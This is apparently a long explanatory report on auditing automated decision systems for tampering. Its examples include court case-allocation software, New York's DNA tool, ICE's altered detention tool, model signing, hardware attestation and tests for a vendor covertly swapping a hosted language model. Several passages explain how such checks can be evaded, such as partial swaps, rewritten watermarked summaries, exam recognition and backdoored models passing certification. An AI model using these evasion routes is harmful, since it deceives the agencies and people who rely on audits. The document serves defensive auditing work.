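In November 2014, suspicion of actual tampering arose over the choice of a judge for the insolvency case of Corporate Commercial Bank. Sofia City Court should have sent the council a record of the first selection, giving an outside body its own copy, but the record never arrived. The court blamed its internet connection. *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System*, from the Bulgarian news agency BTA, reports that the council found no evidence for this. One council member spoke of serious doubts about manipulation. The missing record was a warning sign, but it couldn't show whether anyone had rigged the draw. Two weeks later, BTA's *Judges Association Wants Case Allocation Software Replaced Immediately* reported that judges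 were also demanding an explanation of irregular assignments in other bankruptcy cases at the same court.

Georgia introduced electronic assignment in all its general courts on December 31, 2017. For each draw, the software logs the average caseload, each judge's current number of cases and the random number it generated. It also logs every later action on the case. Georgian Democracy Initiative's *Legal and Technical Analysis of the New System of Case Distribution*, which describes the system as of late 2018, welcomes the logging but finds no rule on who may extract the logs or check them. The High Council of Justice, which administers the system, refused to disclose the algorithm on security grounds, so the organisation had to study the program through a demonstration by the court's own IT staff and then a written description of its functions.

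The organisation warned that the maintenance team could create a user to divert chosen cases before the draw, then delete that user so that nobody could confirm it had existed. The High Council rejected the criticism of its security, replying that staff test changes in a separate environment before release, but said it was also working on improvements. An independent reading of the logs might have helped to settle the matter, but only partly, because the organisation's list of logged items does not include the random seed. Without the seed, an investigator can check that the logged number leads to the named judge, but not that the random-number generator produced that number.

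Some of the influence over who gets a case comes before the draw. A registry official classifies each case, and certain categories bypass random assignment, so the log of a draw can be accurate even if the classification was false. The software also keeps the caseloads of similar judges within three cases of each other. If only two judges are eligible and one is three cases ahead, the next case must go to the other. Court presidents can see these counts, and the Georgian Democracy Initiative argued that the presidents could often predict who would get a case. The High Council denied this.

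Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, assigns cases under a scheme it publishes in advance and posts its assignment logs on its website every week. Anyone can save a copy, which makes it risky to alter the logs later. But the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, found in July 2023 that the logs lacked much of what a party would need to check an assignment. They didn't give the exact time each case arrived, although case numbers depend on the order of arrival. They also didn't name the judges who would hear the case or explain departures from the normal number of judges. When the court moved a case to another panel, it recorded the move in a separate log without giving a reason, and the parties had to find the original assignment themselves.

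For some civil cases, the scheme assigns a judge a fixed share, such as every fifth case, but the parties couldn't confirm from the logs that the software had counted correctly. The committee asked for the specification and source code on July 6, 2023, and the court extended its own reply deadline to August 4. The court's presiding judges could also enlarge some panels from three judges to five after a case had begun, which might turn a minority into a majority, and even a complete record of the original assignment wouldn't prevent that.

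### Proving that a decision followed a secret rule

Agencies often refuse to publish a rule, such as a fraud model, because people could use it to avoid detection. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll devised a method, which he calls *Accountable Algorithms*, for checking decisions without publishing the rule. He and several co-authors developed it in a 2017 article of the same name in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*. In their 2016 Balkinization summary, also titled *Accountable Algorithms*, they recommend identifying which facts about a system must always hold, then designing the system so that overseers can verify those facts even if the rest stays secret.

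At the benefits agency, the procedure would have four steps.

1. Before making any decisions, the agency publishes a commitment to its rule. This is a short code computed from the rule and a secret random number. The code reveals nothing about the rule, but the agency can't later present a different rule that fits it.
2. For each claim, the agency computes the result and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the result comes from applying the committed rule to that claimant's data, without revealing the rule.
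3. The claimant or her lawyer checks the proof against the published commitment.
4. If a dispute reaches court, a judge can order the agency to reveal the rule privately and confirm that it matches the commitment.

An agency can prove that it did a calculation without showing it. Its software turns the calculation into a long list of equations and commits to all the intermediate values. The checker then issues random challenges about them. The agency can always answer if it did the calculation, and would almost certainly be caught if it made up the result. The commitment includes a random number because, with a plain hash, an outsider could work out a simple rule, such as an income limit, by hashing every plausible figure until one matched.

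Random draws need one more precaution, because a court could try different seeds until it got the judge it wanted. To prevent this, the court could commit to a secret number in advance and combine it with a number an outsider supplies afterwards. A party in Tbilisi could then verify a draw without seeing the software's code.

Such a system would catch an insider who swaps the benefits agency's model, because the substitute can't produce valid proofs for the original commitment. These proofs cover each decision, whereas a signed model file shows only which model someone approved. The proofs wouldn't catch falsified income data, because applying the correct rule to a false figure still produces a valid proof. Like a stored hash, they also miss a backdoor planted before the agency committed to the model. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026)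 showed that a dishonest provider can get this kind of certification for a model that behaves badly on new data.

Other researchers have adapted the approach to government secrets. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes that judges, police and companies publish commitments to secret surveillance orders and prove that they acted consistently with them. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* covers cases where the legal rules are also secret.

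### What proofs cost in 2026

Producing a proof takes far longer than checking one. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that checking takes milliseconds to seconds. Producing a proof for one pass through a language model with 13 billion weights takes nearly 15 minutes on a data-centre processor. In a test in *zkComposer* (2026), a smaller language model wrote a short answer in 94.55 milliseconds, and generating the proof took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long.

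These proofs are getting faster to produce. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that an early system needed 88.3 seconds to prove one result from a well-known image-recognition model, and a later one 2.2 seconds. The fastest language-model system that Xia and colleagues list, from a company called Attestable, proves 53 tokens (word fragments) a second for a model with 31 billion weights. They caution that the systems use different hardware and security levels, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

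Even the slower systems may be fast enough for an agency that makes decisions in monthly batches. If proving a fraud score took 2.2 seconds, the benefits agency could prove all 100,000 in about 61 hours on one machine. If it scored each claim with a single pass of a 13-billion-weight language model, proving the scores would take about 31 data-centre processors running day and night, which is expensive but possible. A points-based rule would take far less computation because it needs only a few additions and comparisons.

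Melissaris and colleagues proved that an XGBoost model, a kind that agencies might well use, had been trained on a particular set of about 30,000 credit-card records. The proof took about 22 minutes over a fast network and 38 over a slower one. It covers the model's training rather than its individual decisions, which should be easier to prove. But only the party who takes part in the exchange can verify the proof, so a claimant's lawyer couldn't download it later and check it. The researchers expect that a version anyone could check would take longer to produce.

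Buying such a system is still difficult. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four AI vendors in September and found that none sold proofs of this kind. It rated the technique as needing more research because of its cost for the largest models. An agency would also have to check that the proof covers the actual decision. An earlier version of Beshane's system advertised zero-knowledge proofs, but the released software contained only a dummy proof unrelated to the decisions. Beshane removed it, and the new version provides signed records but no proof that the model ran.

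## Is the model in use the one that was approved?

In April 2011, New York City's crime laboratory, part of the Office of Chief Medical Examiner, began using a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool in criminal cases. The state's Commission on Forensic Science had approved it four months earlier. The laboratory soon took the program offline, changed its code and resumed using it that summer without telling the commission. Outside experts first saw the code in 2016, after the laboratory had used the program in more than 1,300 cases.

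The program follows human-written rules and uses no machine learning. Agencies that use machine-learned models face the same problem, because the version making the decisions may not be the one officials approved.

### The Forensic Statistical Tool

The program assesses mixtures of DNA, such as the traces that several people leave on a gun. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA data if the defendant contributed to the mixture, divided by the probability of the same data if an unknown person did instead. The data support the defendant being a contributor if the ratio is above 1, and the alternative if it is below 1.

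The program calculates a ratio at each of 15 places in the genome, called loci, and multiplies the ratios together, so leaving out one locus can change the answer. Suppose 14 loci together give a ratio of 50 and the last gives 0.1. The full result is 5, which the laboratory would call "limited" support for the prosecution's explanation. Without the last locus, it is 50, or "moderate" support.

The changed program ignored a locus if the frequencies of the DNA variants found there added up to more than 97% in any of four population groups (Buckleton and Curran, 2020, *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software*). The laboratory didn't mention in its reports when this had happened.

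Defence lawyers asked for the code for years, and the laboratory refused. Clinton Hughes, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society, then wrote his own version of the program with the help of college interns and ran it on data from the laboratory's validation study. His colleague Torres recalls that the two programs often agreed, but that when they didn't, the team couldn't tell which was wrong. The team could run this test only because the laboratory had handed over the validation data, on paper, after an earlier court fight.

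In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to give the defence the code. Nathaniel Adams, an engineer working for the defence, found the function that discarded data, but a protective order kept him from discussing the details. Caproni lifted it in October 2017 at the request of ProPublica, which published the code.

In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues ran the program on the laboratory's own 439 validation samples with the function on and off. The function discarded data from 104 of the samples (23.7%). The "off" version only approximates what the commission approved, because the laboratory had not released the original code.

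Discarding the data skewed the ratios towards exclusion for people who had contributed DNA and towards inclusion for people who hadn't. The researchers also compared 40 affected samples with 700 people who had contributed nothing to them. Of these 28,000 comparisons, five changed to a false inclusion when the function was on. About as many changed the other way, and the study's tables show 23 false inclusions both with and without the function. The function could therefore have harmed particular defendants without raising the program's overall rate of false inclusions.

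The laboratory defended both the program and its own silence about the change. Eugene Lien, an assistant director, said in a 2017 affidavit that staff had found a problem with the program's calculations that could skew results, and had rewritten part of the code to fix it. He argued that the change "did not affect the methodology of the program", so the laboratory didn't have to submit it to the commission. Instead of a new validation study, staff ran what they called a performance check. *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the check compared 12 samples, only two of which lost a locus.

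The commission's scientific advisers reviewed the program after defence lawyers complained, and in December 2017 they reported no significant malfunction. Matthews and colleagues disagree that the laboratory's undisclosed change was too minor to report, but they found no evidence that anyone meant to disadvantage defendants. They attribute the change to a sloppy repair.

Audits did not expose the change either. A laboratory official, whose testimony appears in *People v Burrus* (Chun, 2023), said that auditors check protocols, training and paperwork but don't run the software. Fourteen auditors spent four days at the laboratory in 2012, and their organisation then wrote that there had been no software upgrades since the 2010 audit. If the commission had kept a hash of the program it approved, an auditor could have found the change in seconds by comparing that hash with the installed program's.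 Working out whether the change mattered would still have required the code and the validation samples.

### Signing the approved files

A modern model usually consists of several files, and a change to any of them can alter its decisions. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign the files together. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group that works on the security of freely available software.

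At the benefits agency, the procedure would work as follows.

1. When officials approve the fraud model, a program computes a hash of each file and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The program signs the whole list with the agency's secret key and stores the signature in a separate file.
3. An investigator later recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature with the agency's public key.

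The check fails if someone has altered, replaced or removed a file. The chipmaker NVIDIA signs every model version it hosts in its catalogue this way. The list can also include datasets and settings, and the agency should add its cut-off score and the code that prepares claims for scoring. A signature that covers only the weights would not reveal a change like New York's, which was in ordinary code.

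The signed list must date from the approval, and the suspected insider must not be able to replace it. To investigate a decision from last March, the agency also needs a copy of the files that were running then, or a reliable log of their hashes.

If the person who holds the signing key alters the model, it still passes the check, because that person can sign the altered version. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a partial remedy. The Sigstore service issues a certificate tied to the login of the person or program signing the model. The certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model, and the service records the signature in a log that others can monitor. An insider at the agency could still sign a second model, but the log would show which account signed it and when. Someone would then have to notice that there were two signatures but only one approval. This comparison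 would not expose the tampering if the head of the agency had approved the altered model.

### Records of data, code and training

Investigators who suspect that a model was already bad when officials approved it need its provenance, meaning the documented origin and history of the model, its data and its code. A software bill of materials, for example, lists a program's components, so an investigator can check whether an agency used a library that attackers are known to have compromised.

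These lists need protection too. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* notes that version 2.3 of SPDX, a popular format for them, has no signature, so an attacker who alters a component can also replace its hash in the list to match. C2PA, an industry coalition best known for its standard for labelling photos and videos, recommends signing the list, as well as creating signed records of the training data, the model and its outputs.

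The record for a fine-tuned model would identify the original model and the extra data. It could also cover checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save during training. The benefits agency could run its saved checkpoints on claims with the odd employer spelling and find the first one that treated them too leniently. That would narrow the search to the data used between that checkpoint and the previous one. C2PA notes that an attacker can poison a model through the order of the training data or through how developers split the data between training and testing, so the records should cover both.

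For this to work, staff have to compute the hashes as they collect the data, and keep the data as well as the hashes, since nobody can rebuild a dataset from its hash. A dishonest data scientist can still plant false claims before signing, which gives the poisoned dataset a valid record. The signature then mainly helps show who submitted the data and when. The data scientist could also sign a clean dataset and train on a different one, and the agency might have to repeat the training to find out.

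### Hardware attestation

A signed model can remain unchanged on a disk while the server runs something else. Hardware attestation is meant to detect this. As software loads into a protected area of the processor, the chip computes a hash of it and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. The agency compares the signed result with the hashes of the approved code and model.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured how much protection slowed a language model with 8 billion weights running on an NVIDIA H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, it reduced output from 971 tokens a second to 943, or about 3%. With a single request, it reduced output by about 15%. An agency that scores claims in monthly batches could tolerate either slowdown.

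The agency must know beforehand what hashes to expect for the model and all the software around it. It must also save the chip's reports as the system runs, because it can't request them retroactively. Finally, it must be sure that its answers come from the machine that produced the report, since a vendor could attest one server and run the system on another.

If a dishonest official put the altered model's hash on the approved list, the chip will correctly report a match. Cai and colleagues also observe that attestation replaces trust in the operator with trust in the hardware manufacturer. That is an improvement if the agency suspects its own staff or its vendor, who would find it much harder to corrupt a chip than to swap a file.

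### When the vendor runs the model

Suppose the benefits agency also pays a vendor for access to a language model that reads claimants' letters and drafts recommendations. The model runs on the vendor's computers, so the agency has no file to hash and sees only the text the model returns. The vendor could substitute a cheaper model, or an employee could substitute one that favours certain claimants.

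Cai and colleagues tried the available tests on openly published models, which they could also run themselves. Most of their experiments concerned quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources. The quantized version behaves almost like the original, so the substitution is hard to detect.

Asking a model to identify itself was of limited use. Without a misleading instruction, models gave their correct model family but seldom their correct size. An instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often made other models give a false name.

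They also trained classifiers to tell whether an answer came from the original or a quantized version of a model, using 10,000 answers from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had used the same approach to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same family with about 80%.

Standard exams can similarly miss a substituted model. One model with 70 billion weights scored 78.17% on a general knowledge exam, and its quantized version scored 77.84%. A vendor could also recognise a well-known exam and send its questions to the approved model.

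Model equality testing, a more general method, collects many answers to the same prompts from the vendor and from a trusted copy. It measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token, then computes

MMD² = (average similarity within the vendor's answers) + (average similarity within the trusted answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

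If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, the tester repeatedly pools the two sets, splits them at random and recalculates. In the experiments, the threshold allowed false alarms 5% of the time. When 20% of the answers came from the quantized model, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, so it could not detect the swap.

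A simpler test is to turn off the randomness and check whether the answers are identical to those from a copy of the approved model, but a mismatch is almost no evidence of substitution. When the researchers sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of the same models, no answer matched exactly. They attribute this to differences in hardware and software.

Log probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each token in its output, worked better. They change even when the model is only quantized. But they also vary somewhat with the hardware, and the agency needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Several large providers did not offer log probabilities in March 2025, and a vendor that wanted to hide a change could stop offering them.

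### Small shares and hidden temperatures

A dishonest vendor can make substitution harder to detect by using the cheaper model for only some requests. If it does so for 10% of them, the average answer shifts a tenth as far as it would with a complete swap, while the random variation between answers stays the same. For a test that compares averages, halving the share of substituted answers roughly quadruples the number of answers the agency needs to detect them.

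A change in sampling temperature can also be mistaken for a change of model. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random. The temperature determines how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, the split becomes about 94% to 6% at 0.5 and 67% to 33% at 2. If an honest vendor raises the temperature, the model will produce more unusual wording and more mistakes, which a tester would also expect from a cheaper model. Vendors often don't publish the setting.

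*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for both temperature changes and partial swaps of the model. Its premise is that a temperature change makes all the answers slightly more or less probable under the approved model, while a partial swap adds a few that are very improbable. The tester needs the prompts, one answer to each and the approved model's weights.

The tester runs the approved model on each prompt and answer to find the probability it would have given each token. The surprise of a token, s, is the negative logarithm of that probability. The model's probabilities also determine the average surprise to expect at that point, H, and its variance, σ². The score for a whole answer is

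z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²,

where the sums run over all its tokens. An answer with a score of 3 is three standard deviations more surprising than the approved model's typical output.

Next, the tester tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one that brings the total of the scores closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of the vendor's unknown settings. The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3. To decide how many are too many, the tester generates honest answers under 16 to 19 plausible combinations of settings and bases the limit on the worst combination. In the main experiments, the limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

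The researchers tried the test on 26 apparently honest services hosting two openly published models. None triggered a false alarm more than 6.9% of the time. They then mixed in real answers from other models. The table shows how often the test, using 200 answers, detected the swap when the vendor claimed to be running Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | 5% swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
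| Model from another company, short answers | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller model from the same family, short answers | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| Previous release, short answers | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Previous release, long answers | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous release on the developer's own platform, long answers | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The median detection rate for a 10% swap was 99% across all 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. After the researchers adjusted model equality testing to tolerate the same range of honest settings, it detected none of the 10% swaps it was tested on. An audit with the new test cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one processor.

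An honest vendor can fail the test by doing something the tester didn't allow for. One service openly added its own instructions to every prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Leaving out settings that discourage repetition raised the false alarm rate for the model developer's own service to 26.9%. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask the vendor about its settings before accusing it of fraud.

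The test is also better suited to catching a vendor who is cutting costs than an insider who is protecting a few people. If an employee swapped the model for only 50 of the agency's 100,000 monthly claims, a random sample of 200 answers would have about a 90% chance of containing none of them. The experiments also used different models as substitutes, whereas a copy of the approved model with a backdoor might produce almost the same text as the original until an input contained the trigger.

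### A watermark in the summary

Some vendors return a short summary of the model's reasoning along with its answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this summary to carry a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the model.

Before the service starts, a trusted auditor assigns each model a secret list of about 30% of all tokens and trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries favour the tokens on its list. The auditor later counts how many tokens in a summary are on the claimed model's list and compares the count with what is normal for that model. The auditor no longer needs the prompts or the weights to do this.

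The method detected on average 99.9% of substituted summaries in mathematics, 97.5% in general questions and 100% in programming, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine summaries. The lowest detection rate for any pair of models was 87.4%. The experiments used four small models, with 1.5 billion to 7 billion weights.

Because the auditor tests each summary separately, detection depends much less on how many the vendor swaps. In tests on mathematics and general questions where only 5% of outputs came from a substitute model, the method found at least 82% of those outputs for every pair of models. But false alarms become a serious problem when swaps are rare. If the benefits agency tested 100,000 summaries and 50 came from a substitute, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 summaries from the approved model and correctly flag at most 50.

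The vendor must cooperate by using the auditor's add-on in its system. It could still cheat by rewriting the summaries, which reduced the average detection rate in mathematics to 79%. A substitute trained to imitate watermarked summaries passed up to 62.9% of the time, depending on the models. The vendor could also use the approved model to write the summary and another to write the recommendation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method tests only the summary, so the agency would need other proof that the same model wrote the recommendation.

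### Testing last year's answers

Researchers usually assume that the tester can send the model new questions. But an investigator may have only last year's recommendations from a service that the vendor has since shut down or updated, so new questions would not test the system that made those recommendations.

| Method | What the agency must have kept | Use on last year's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model's name, or setting an exam | The replies from last year | None, unless someone ran the test then |
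| Model equality testing | Several answers to each prompt | Rarely possible, since each claim normally gets one answer |
| Text classifier | The answers, plus samples from the approved model and likely substitutes | Can separate very different models, but not quantized versions |
| Log probabilities | The values returned with each answer, plus the approved weights | Works well if the vendor supplied them |
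| API-TAIL | Prompts, unedited answers and the approved weights | Possible without the vendor's help |
| Summary watermark | The summaries and the auditor's secret lists | Possible only if the auditor set it up beforehand |
| Hardware attestation | The chip's signed reports | Possible only if the reports cover the period and the answers |

API-TAIL is the most promising of these for an agency that made no special preparations. It needs only one answer per prompt and can estimate an unknown temperature from the answers. The vendor also could not have prepared for the test, because the prompts were real claims. At the speed Mei and colleagues report, scoring a month's 100,000 answers would take 17 to 67 hours on one processor. The agency could test each week's answers separately to find when a swap began.

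The agency would need the complete prompts, including its own standing instructions, and the text exactly as the vendor returned it, because a caseworker's corrections could look like another model's output. It would also have to recalculate the limit using answers to similar claims that are known to come from the approved model, since the published limits are based on conversations, mathematics and programming. If the answers were kept in a tamper-evident log, the agency could also rule out later editing.

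The weights may be the hardest item to get. Anyone can download the models in the experiments, but many commercial vendors keep their weights secret. If the suspected vendor did so, the agency would have to ask it for the approved model, and would need a hash or signature from the time of approval to check that it had received the right one.

Signed answers would make such an investigation much easier. Sharif proposes in an Internet-Draft that AI services sign each output together with a record of the model that produced it. (Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft for discussion as a possible internet standard.) The agency could store the signature with the claim and check it years later without the model's weights. But a vendor that controls the signing key could sign a substitute model's answer under the approved model's name, so the key would have to be in attested hardware that signs only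 the approved model's outputs.

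## Can tampering be seen in the decisions alone?

An outsider who can't get a system's code or logs may still be able to get its decisions and look for a sudden change in them. The best-documented example involves a tool that U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses when deciding whether to detain immigrants it arrests. ICE itself altered the tool, not an intruder or a rogue employee, but the case shows how outsiders can detect an unannounced change.

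### The tool that stopped recommending release

ICE introduced the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide in January 2013. Officers answer up to 178 questions about each person, according to BuzzFeed News' *The Trump Administration Now Jails Nearly Every Immigrant It Arrests*, and the software rates the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding as low, medium or high. It originally made one of four recommendations: release, detention with the option of bond (a deposit that people lose if they fail to appear), detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. A supervisor made the final decision in every case.

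In February 2015, under President Obama, ICE removed the bond recommendation from the tool. In June 2017, under President Trump, it removed the release recommendation as well, so the tool could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE told its field offices about the second change by email but did not announce it publicly. Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues later cited the email as evidence against the agency in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction* (2020).

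Reuters investigated because ICE was releasing so few people, and reported the 2017 change in June 2018. A BuzzFeed journalist's request for ICE's internal documents (Singer-Vine, 2018) quotes the agency's confirmation to Reuters that it had removed the recommendation, and its reminder that staff could override the tool. Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention* quotes the official reason for the change, which was to bring the tool into line with an executive order on immigration enforcement.

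Two sets of freedom-of-information requests, both of which ended in lawsuits, then produced much more detail. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) obtained records of individual cases from ICE's New York office. Evans and Koulish obtained the scoring rules and training materials (*Manipulating Risk*, 2020). *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) analyses the New York records, and the table gives its figures for people whom the law allowed ICE to release.

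| Year | Tool recommended bond | Tool recommended release | ICE released or offered bond, all cases | ICE released or offered bond, lowest-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,341 | 61 | 40% | 56% |
| 2014 | 580 | 292 | 40% | 65% |
| 2015 | 26 | 80 | 8% | 24% |
| 2016 | 0 | 83 | 6% | 39% |
| 2017 | 0 | 148 | 3% | 14% |
| 2018 | 0 | 0 | 2% | 4% |
| 2019 (part) | 0 | 5 | 2% | 4% |

The lowest-risk cases are people whom the tool rated low for both danger and flight.

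An option that disappears is easy to spot in such a table. In 2016 the tool recommended release in 83 of 1,524 cases. At the same rate, it would have recommended release about 179 times in 2018, but it never did. The five recommendations in 2019 don't fit the official description of the change and may be recording errors. The bond column also conflicts with a statement in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* that the tool could still make recommendations on bond, because it had made none in New York since 2015.

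### What the court made of the numbers

The NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, sued in February 2020. They argued that ICE's New York office had a secret policy of releasing nobody, although the law required it to consider each person individually. ICE denied having such a policy.

The judge granted the plaintiffs a preliminary injunction, largely because of the statistics. *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Hellerstein, 2020) compares decisions before and after June 6, 2017. From January 2013 until that date, ICE released 2,227 of 13,532 people and offered bond to another 1,719. From then until September 2019, it released 109 of about 6,800 and offered bond to four. Among the lowest-risk people, the share who were released or offered bond fell from 47% to just under 4%.

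ICE offered several innocent explanations, including that 2,108 of its 2,477 New York arrests in the 2019 fiscal year were of people with a conviction or pending charges, and that more released immigrants nationwide were failing to appear at hearings. Hellerstein replied that neither point could explain an abrupt fall, because ICE did not claim that these numbers had changed markedly around 2017. Arrests of people without a criminal background had gone up, which should have made releases more common. He concluded that ICE "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows".

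He ordered the office to stop using any practice stricter than those in force before June 6, 2017. That November, an ICE official testified that the office was still using the altered tool. The parties settled in 2022. ICE agreed to consider each case individually and supply quarterly data but still denied ever having a no-release policy, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022). Newsday reports that Hellerstein found ICE in violation of the settlement in 2025. Between March 2022 and February 2025, the office released 0.8% of people and set bond for 0.4%.

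### Finding the date of a change

The lawyers already had a date to test. An investigator without one can use change-point analysis, a group of methods for finding when a series of outcomes shifted. The simplest version tries every possible date, assuming one release rate before it and another after it, and measures how well the two rates fit the decisions. For a period with n cases and k releases, the best-fitting rate is p = k/n, and the fit is

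ℓ = k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p).

The investigator adds the values of ℓ for the two periods and chooses the date with the highest total. Even random data will have a best date, so the investigator then shuffles the months into random order many times and repeats the search each time. If the real series fits a break much better than nearly all the shuffled ones do, chance is an unlikely explanation.

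For all the New York cases in the table, this search puts the break between 2014 and 2015. ICE had already cut the share of people it released or offered bond from 40% to 6% before the release option disappeared. The comparison in court hid this earlier drop because it combined the generous years of 2013 and 2014 with the much stricter ones that followed. Hellerstein acknowledged that the timing was uncertain, but thought it was enough that a large change had clearly happened between 2015 and 2017.

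The result is different for the lowest-risk cases, where a break after 2014 and a break after 2016 fit almost equally well, and a model with both fits far better than a model with either alone. The second break is hard to see in the overall rate because this group was small, with only 120 people in 2016.

Even if an investigator correctly dates a change in the decisions, the software may not have changed on that date. Koulish and Evans measured how often supervisors overrode the tool's recommendations for people it considered a low danger to the public. The rate rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May, then dropped in June, when the tool stopped making the recommendations that supervisors had been rejecting. An investigator with only the final decisions might have looked for a software update in February, although what changed then was how people used the software. Separate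 records of recommendations and decisions allow investigators to distinguish a change in the software from a change in how people use it.

### Changes that look like something else

The supervisors' behaviour changed after an executive order in January 2017 and memos in February that called for stricter enforcement. A new policy can therefore produce the same sudden shift as a secret change to the code. A change in who enters the system can do the same. Documented quotes an NYCLU lawyer as saying that ICE arrested lower-risk people less often under President Biden. That would reduce the release rate even if officers judged every case fairly. The low rates after the 2022 settlement are therefore weaker evidence of tampering on their own than the fall in 2017, when arrests were shifting toward lower-risk people.

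A change to the software can also look like a change in the people. Belsher and colleagues found another alteration from June 2017 in a scoring table that ICE had to hand over during the lawsuit. The tool had previously given 14 risk points to people who entered the country unlawfully after 2014, none to those who entered earlier and one if the date was unknown. The new version appears to have given all three groups 14 points, and a total of 10 was enough for a "high risk" rating. The outcome data would have made it seem that ICE was arresting riskier people.

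If this change made it harder to get a low-risk rating, the people who still got one after June 2017 should have been at least as safe to release as those who got one before. ICE nevertheless detained nearly all of them, which makes the fall in their release rate more suspicious.

Drift usually causes a gradual change rather than a sudden one, but an attacker can imitate it by shielding five claims in the first month, ten in the second and so on. A comparison group helps with both problems. If flags fall in one region but not in a similar region that uses the same rules, a national rise in rents or a new national policy is unlikely to explain the drop. The New York investigators had no unaffected office to use as a comparison, because ICE had changed the tool everywhere.

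### Fifty missing flags

The rate in the New York data fell from 40% to 2%, a much larger change than the insider at the benefits agency makes by removing 50 of 2,000 flags a month.

Even an untouched system won't flag exactly 2,000 claims every month. If each of 100,000 claims independently has a 2% chance of a flag, the standard deviation of the monthly total is

√(100,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 44.

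A loss of 50 flags lowers the monthly total by about 1.1 standard deviations. Chance alone produces a total that low or lower in roughly one month in eight, so the drop would not stand out.

Over a year, the insider removes 600 flags. Random variation grows more slowly than this loss because months with high and low counts partly cancel out. The standard deviation for 12 months is 44 × √12, or about 152, so the loss is about 3.9 standard deviations. Chance would produce a loss that large only about once in 20,000 years of data.

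But this calculation assumes that the agency knows the true flag rate and that the rate never changes. If the agency has to estimate the normal rate from the previous year's flags, the estimate has its own random error, and the shortfall is only about 2.8 standard deviations. Real claims also vary with the seasons and the economy. If these variations move the expected number of flags up or down by about 100 from month to month, the shortfall over a year is only 1.6 standard deviations, even when the long-run average is known exactly. A lasting fall in the true rate from 2% to 1.95% would remove as many flags as the insider does.

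The number of flags may not drop at all. If the insider's accomplices submit 50 new fraudulent claims each month, an untampered system would flag about 2,050 claims, while the system with the exemption flags the usual 2,000. The total would also stay the same if the agency always flagged the 2,000 highest-scoring claims, because 50 other claims would replace the exempted ones.

Tampering is much easier to see when it affects a group that the investigator can identify. Suppose all 50 claims come from one of the agency's 20 local offices, where the algorithm normally flags 100 of 5,000 claims a month. The standard deviation for that office is about 10 flags, so a drop to 50 is five standard deviations. The depositors in Zhengzhou spotted such a pattern without any statistics. But an investigator who checks thousands of groups will find some large drops by chance, and should test any suspicious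 group again on data from other months.

Totals can therefore expose a broad change, such as a moved threshold or a missing option, and a narrow change that affects a recognisable group. They are nearly useless for detecting a few dozen favours scattered across the caseload, as they would have been for detecting the rigged lottery draws. Even a clear statistical break doesn't show who caused it or whether they meant to conceal it.

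### How many past decisions to recheck

An investigator can also recheck individual decisions. Auditors use a method called discovery sampling to work out how many they need to examine for a good chance of finding at least one bad case. (Election auditors use related methods to check vote counts against paper ballots.)

Suppose someone altered a fraction f of all decisions. A randomly chosen decision is clean with probability 1 − f, and n of them are all clean with probability of about (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered decision, this has to be 5% or less, so

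n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f), or roughly 3/f.

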